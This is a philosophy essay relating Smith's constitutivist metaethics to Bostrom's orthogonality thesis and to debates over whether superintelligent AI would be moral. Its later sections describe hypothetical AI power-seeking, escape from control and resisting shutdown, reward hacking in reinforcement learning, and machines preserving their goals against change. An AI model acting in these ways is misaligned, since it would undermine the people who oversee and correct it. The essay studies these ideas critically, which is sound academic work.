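Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism*, attacked an earlier version of this argument. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, explains how it began. If a man wants to believe something whatever the evidence, being good at getting what he wants will make him bad at knowing the world. A stronger desire not to interfere with his own thinking would remove the conflict, so Smith inferred that an ideal agent would have it. He extended the desire to the agent's future self, and then to other people, because the agent depends on them too.

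In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman sets out Bukoski's objections and defends Smith against several of them. One objection is that a good thing of its kind need not preserve itself, since a good missile destroys itself when it hits the target. Lindeman replies that a missile has a job to finish, whereas an agent is never finished with things like caring for her family or staying healthy. This is true of most people, but an agent might want only to complete one cathedral, and Smith says that an agent's function is to realise her desires whatever they are.

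Bukoski also objects that other people are not relevantly like one's future self. Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need them to be, because any agent might one day depend on any other. Someone who wants not to interfere with anyone is therefore protected in more possible situations. But she acknowledges in a note that the person you help today may use his abilities to obstruct you tomorrow. An agent who cared only about her own future might do better to help her friends and disable her enemies.

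Another objection is that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An ideal agent may be an excellent example of an agent or the fully rational advisor whose desires determine our reasons. Showing that the excellent agent has a desire doesn't show that the advisor has it. Lindeman answers that a good advisor's beliefs must not be true only by luck, so she needs any desire that protects her ability to think. This argument is convincing for the desire not to sabotage her own thinking, but less so for a desire to protect the thinking of strangers.

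In his 2024 paper, Smith mentions Bukoski only when discussing the worry that the conclusion is too vague. The conclusion doesn't specify how to weigh helping against not interfering. If a friend wants to take a drug that will damage his mind, stopping him interferes with his choice, and leaving him alone fails to protect his capacities. Davis argues that not interfering should normally come first.

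The vagueness doesn't trouble Smith. He thinks people can make these reasons more precise by agreeing on social rules. Philosophers can also return to reflective equilibrium, starting from the reasons to help and not to interfere instead of from their existing moral convictions. This answers the charge of vagueness, but only if the argument has already established those reasons.

### Derived from agency or built into "ideal"?

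David Enoch has long argued that the nature of agency alone cannot yield authoritative norms. According to Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Enoch thinks constitutivists must presuppose something further. In *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, Enoch presses the point against Smith by asking why we should care about the function of agency. Lindeman replies that Smith doesn't have to make anyone care, but only has to show that the function of agency explains why everyone has certain reasons.

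Smith begins with the ordinary idea that a good agent is good at getting what she wants. By this standard, a powerful Dalek that wants to exterminate people is an excellent agent, and a desire not to interfere would only hold it back. Smith then ranks agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. The Dalek ranks low only if it has a reason not to exterminate people, which is what Smith needs to prove.

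Smith's proof depends on preferring theories of reasons that ideal agents would follow more reliably, and it isn't clear why such theories should be more likely to be true. On a Stoic theory, for example, the only thing anyone has reason to do is to accept whatever happens. Other people could do little to stop a perfect Stoic from acting on her reasons, short of drugging or killing her. Few of us would take this reliability as evidence for the theory. Smith does not claim to have shown that his conception of an ideal agent is better than every rival, and leaves that for another occasion.

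The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. A desire not to interfere helps make everyone more reliable under that assumption, but an agent with that desire who lived among hostile beings such as Daleks might achieve less than one who was simply well armed.

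## What the dispute implies for the orthogonality thesis, 2012 to 2026

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that even if all fully rational agents would want the same things, a machine might not want them, however intelligent it is. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

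*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the orthogonality thesis's role in a common argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Power is useful for achieving most goals, so a skilled agent will tend to seek it whatever its final goals are. This might not be alarming if skill also brought a concern for human welfare, but the thesis implies that skill need not bring such a concern.

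### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which agents are possible, not how easy they would be to build.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding.

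Bostrom finds support for the thesis in the Humean theory of motivation, citing Smith's 1987 defence of it in a footnote. If beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, a machine could learn everything about what is good and still not care. But this support is limited, because Smith's 1994 theory keeps the Humean view and still allows beliefs about reasons to produce new desires. Moral knowledge could therefore change what an agent wants, provided the agent is rational in Smith's sense.

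Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if, contrary to Hume, some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might even be so unlike humans that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

He gives a similar answer about moral facts. Even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be faultless at choosing means to its goals and still lack some other ability that full rationality requires, or one that it would need to understand those facts.

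### The objection from moral knowledge

The objection that Bostrom is answering can be written out as follows:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it to do what is right.
4. So it would not keep an immoral final goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the assumptions behind the first three steps realism, cognitivism and internalism, and their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". By "cognitivism" he means that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, though philosophers more often use the word for the view that moral judgements express beliefs.

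His internalism is stronger than Smith's because it holds that moral knowledge compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act, whereas Smith's practicality requirement allows other desires to outweigh the moral one. The objection depends on the stronger version, because a machine with a weak desire to spare people and a much stronger desire for paperclips would still make the paperclips.

Copp is a moral realist, but his objections weaken the claim that knowing the moral facts would motivate an agent. Smith expects moral beliefs to motivate because he takes them to be beliefs about what one's fully rational self would want. If Copp is right that people's reasons do not match those desires, this explanation fails. If Smith's defence of the practicality requirement also fails, he has given no good argument that an agent who knows what is right but doesn't care must be irrational.

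Doubts about convergence affect the two earlier steps. On Smith's 1994 theory, moral facts exist only if all fully rational agents would converge, so the objection fails if they would not. A realist like Copp can keep the moral facts, but it is less clear that intelligence would lead to knowledge of them. Smith's invented philosophers Shinger and Shcanlon both reason very well and still reach different moral conclusions. At least one of them is wrong, and greater intelligence might only make him better at defending his mistake.

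In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, as Copp is, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker version than the objection needs.

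### Future Tuesdays and general intelligence

Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considers this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

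For example, on Monday the man might arrange for a dentist to drill his teeth without anaesthetic on Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. He could carry out this terrible plan with great skill, predicting that he will want to cancel on Tuesday morning and paying a large deposit or asking a friend to drive him there so that he goes through with it.

Some opponents of the orthogonality thesis draw the opposite lesson. They argue that a man who ignores pain on Tuesdays would, if he were really intelligent, notice that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would stop ignoring it. Similarly, a machine far more intelligent than any human would notice that paperclips are not worth pursuing. They accept that we can imagine a brilliant machine that never notices this, but reply that we can also imagine one that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which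 it rejects, and we don't expect such a machine to exist. If a machine can discover mathematical truths by reflection, they see no reason why it couldn't discover moral ones.

A man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is an imperfect analogy for a machine that wants only paperclips. He cares about pain on other days, and on Tuesdays once they arrive, so his indifference fits badly with his other desires. Smith's demand for coherent and unified desires would count against it. The machine wants paperclips equally on every day of the week, so it has no such exception to correct. Anyone who criticises its goal needs grounds that do not depend on what it already wants, and it is doubtful that reason alone can supply them.

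Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offer an argument that does not depend on whether particular desires are irrational. They think people who predict disaster use "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general intelligence, like a human's but greater, when they predict that superintelligent machines will escape human control. They mean skill in serving a given goal when they claim that such machines could have any goal. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for this kind of skill. But people with general intelligence can also question their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that it matters more for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

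Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a machine capable of this thought could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose it could have the first thought but not the second.

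Dung discusses a related suggestion by Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning about the world in general. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, designers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. An immoral superintelligence would then be unlikely but still possible, so we could have much less to fear even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

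### Why a capable agent might keep a bad goal

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider whether its final goal was a good one, but it would need a standard for comparing goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips while it is wondering, so it will ask which goal would lead to more of them. In most situations, that will be its present goal.

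There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip in reach. The captor offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the captive changes its goal. The captive agrees only because this will yield the most paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because he assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute. If moral knowledge did compel agents to act, the machine would stop judging everything by the number of paperclips. He therefore treats the Tall Order as uncertain, and concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even if the Tall Order is true, people might not be safe. If the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible,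 a moral machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than we can.

Dung answers internalists differently, by granting them the strong view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Internalists of this kind usually say that amoralists don't make genuine moral judgements, as Smith does in his book. They can say the same about a machine that writes excellent ethics papers, announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung remarks that this is "not comforting", since their theory implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong.

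His reply leaves supporters of the objection with a difficult choice. They could say that nobody knows a moral fact without being moved by it, but then a machine might be enormously intelligent and still lack moral knowledge. Or they could say that moral knowledge requires only getting the answers right. Intelligence may well lead to that kind of knowledge, but then it is unclear why it would motivate anyone.

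Smith's practicality requirement helps them even less, because it links moral judgement to motivation only on the condition that the person is practically rational. A practically irrational person can make a genuine moral judgement and remain unmoved. Dung points out that a superintelligence might fail to meet any such condition.

This argument about amoralists is close to Copp's dispute with Smith but was not influenced by it. Dung, Häggström, and Müller and Cannon cite neither Copp nor Smith. The nearest link is that Dung cites a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia article that reports Copp's doubts about the reliability of moral motivation.

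In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong doesn't cite Copp or Smith. He sets moral realism aside and asks what else would have to be true if the orthogonality thesis were false. He excludes goals that are too complicated to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that there would have to be at least one remaining goal that no society could design a highly capable system to pursue, even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and huge resources.

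He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what an action would lead to. A less intelligent machine that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle which action would produce the most of them, and then do it. Together they would make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. An opponent who replied that the oracle would see what was going on and refuse to answer would have to hold that nothing can predict the results of actions very well unless it also cares about what is right. Smith's theory does not support a claim that strong.

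Armstrong also argues against what he calls convergence, the prediction that all superintelligent machines designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds this implausible partly because designers with other goals would do everything they could to prevent it. Smith's convergence is instead about fully rational agents, whether or not anyone could build one.

Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. Designers can choose almost any measure of reward and train a system to increase it well. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles endlessly, collecting rewards without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also be used to train a superintelligence, whose abilities would be much broader.

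### Three meanings of "intelligence"

If "intelligence" means instrumental skill, the objection fails. A machine that deals with people may well learn what they consider right and wrong, since this helps it predict them, but it need not want to do what is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrates this by supposing that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many with no special difficulty. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations without being paid.

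Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that a highly intelligent machine with a pointless goal is possible, from a strong form, that such a machine need not be twisted or inefficient. The strong form would be false if the machine could keep its goal only by being unable to see how pointless it was, and if this inability also made it less capable. Opponents would do best to argue for that, but Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays doesn't establish it, because the man can plan as well as anyone.

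If "intelligence" means full rationality in Smith's sense, the objection is much stronger. If convergence holds, every fully rational agent has the same relevant desires, and we don't need a separate argument that moral knowledge motivates. But a fully rational agent can't have any false beliefs, and a machine could defeat every army on earth without coming close to that ideal. And if convergence fails, even a fully rational agent might be murderous. Sobel argues that Smith gave us no good reason to expect convergence. Copp's first objection raises a further problem, since fully rational agents might all want the same thing without anyone having a reason to do it.

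Finally, we could make the objection's conclusion true by definition by defining rationality so that nobody with bad ends counts as rational. But as Yudkowsky points out, a machine that can build structures around a star to capture its energy is no less powerful if we decline to call it intelligent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the problem by using "intelligence" for accepting and pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for governing the pursuit. It concedes that the boundary is not sharp, which leaves some room for Müller and Cannon's view that general intelligence includes an ability to question goals.

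### Ideal advisors and actual agents

Smith's theory is about what a fully rational version of an agent would want the agent to do, not what the agent will do. The fully rational version of the angry squash player wants him to leave the court, but he may stay and hit his opponent. Similarly, the fully rational version of a superintelligent machine might want the machine to leave people alone. That version is imaginary, so it can affect the machine's behaviour only if the machine forms a belief about what that version would want and this belief changes the machine's desires.

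Smith thinks that a moral belief would motivate a practically rational agent. A machine that held the belief but wasn't motivated by it would be irrational by his standard, but might be just as good at planning. People who don't act on their moral judgements are sometimes depressed or exhausted, which makes them less capable in other ways. We have no reason to assume that a machine's indifference would make it less capable.

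The same limit applies to Smith's 2024 argument from agency, on which all ideal agents want to help others and not to interfere with them. Smith holds that every agent capable of reflection is subject to moral requirements, including any superintelligent machine that can reflect. A machine without these two desires would be open to criticism, but it might ignore the criticism, and it might lack the self-control that Smith gives his ideal agents. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), Smith uses the approach to derive two moral principles, but these too are about how agents ought to act.

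Some very capable machines might have no normative reasons at all. According to Smith, an agent has normative reasons only if it can believe that it is open to criticism when it fails, without excuse, to do what it has reason to do. Infants and great white sharks cannot believe this, so they have desires and act on them but have no normative reasons. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that lacked the idea of justified criticism would be more like a shark than a wicked person. It would have desires and great engineering skill but no normative reasons.

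Borrowing from Armstrong, Häggström pictures a machine that revises its final goal from time to time, and so moves through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the machine could settle almost anywhere in that space. If the Tall Order is true, it would settle on the goal that morality prescribes. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of goals on which it could settle. Smith's ideal agents would occupy a region of the space, since they share two desires and can differ in everything else. But his argument doesn't imply that a machine would move towards that region as it became more capable.

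### Learned values and rational convergence

Some recent critics of the argument for AI catastrophe appeal to the behaviour of existing language models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes how its author asked a model whether a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model said no and gave moral reasons. The paper uses this answer to challenge the assumption that superintelligent agents would have only a primitive understanding of morality. The answer is fair evidence about what models understand, but whether a future agent would care about what it understood is a separate question, as Dung's amoral machine illustrates.

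Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. These models learn to predict text from billions of documents written by people who mostly condemn murder and theft. When asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to choose "evil" than "OK". Heylighen concludes that a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

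If Heylighen is right, models have values like ours because they learned from our writing. This differs from Smith's convergence, in which reason would lead agents to the same desires whatever desires they started with. A model that learned from very different texts would presumably acquire different values, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

Heylighen also argues that no agent could pursue a single goal intelligently in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>. Living things cope because they have many values, which direct their attention to what is relevant. But programs such as AlphaZero, whose only goal is to win, play chess better than any human because they have learned which moves are worth considering.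 The world is much more complicated than a chessboard, and an agent may need many learned preferences to deal with it. These don't have to be moral preferences, since a wolf's values also direct its attention effectively when they lead it to the weakest sheep.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers how machines might come to share human values without being forced to. They might discover objective moral facts, or adopt cooperative norms because any social being does better with them. Sekatskaya thinks that moral realism would give us only "a decent chance" of agreement, because it would leave open what the moral values are and how people or machines discover them. Sekatskaya also points out that a free agent can recognise an obligation and still not fulfil it. Cooperative norms would attract a machine only as long as it benefited from cooperating.

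A machine that could rewrite itself might therefore be tempted to delete its concern for humans. Sekatskaya answers with the example of a pill that would stop us caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and a machine that truly identified with humane values might refuse to delete them for the same reason. Yudkowsky has a similar example, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. But Yudkowsky uses it to argue that intelligent agents protect whatever goals they already have, so a machine that wanted only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about babies.
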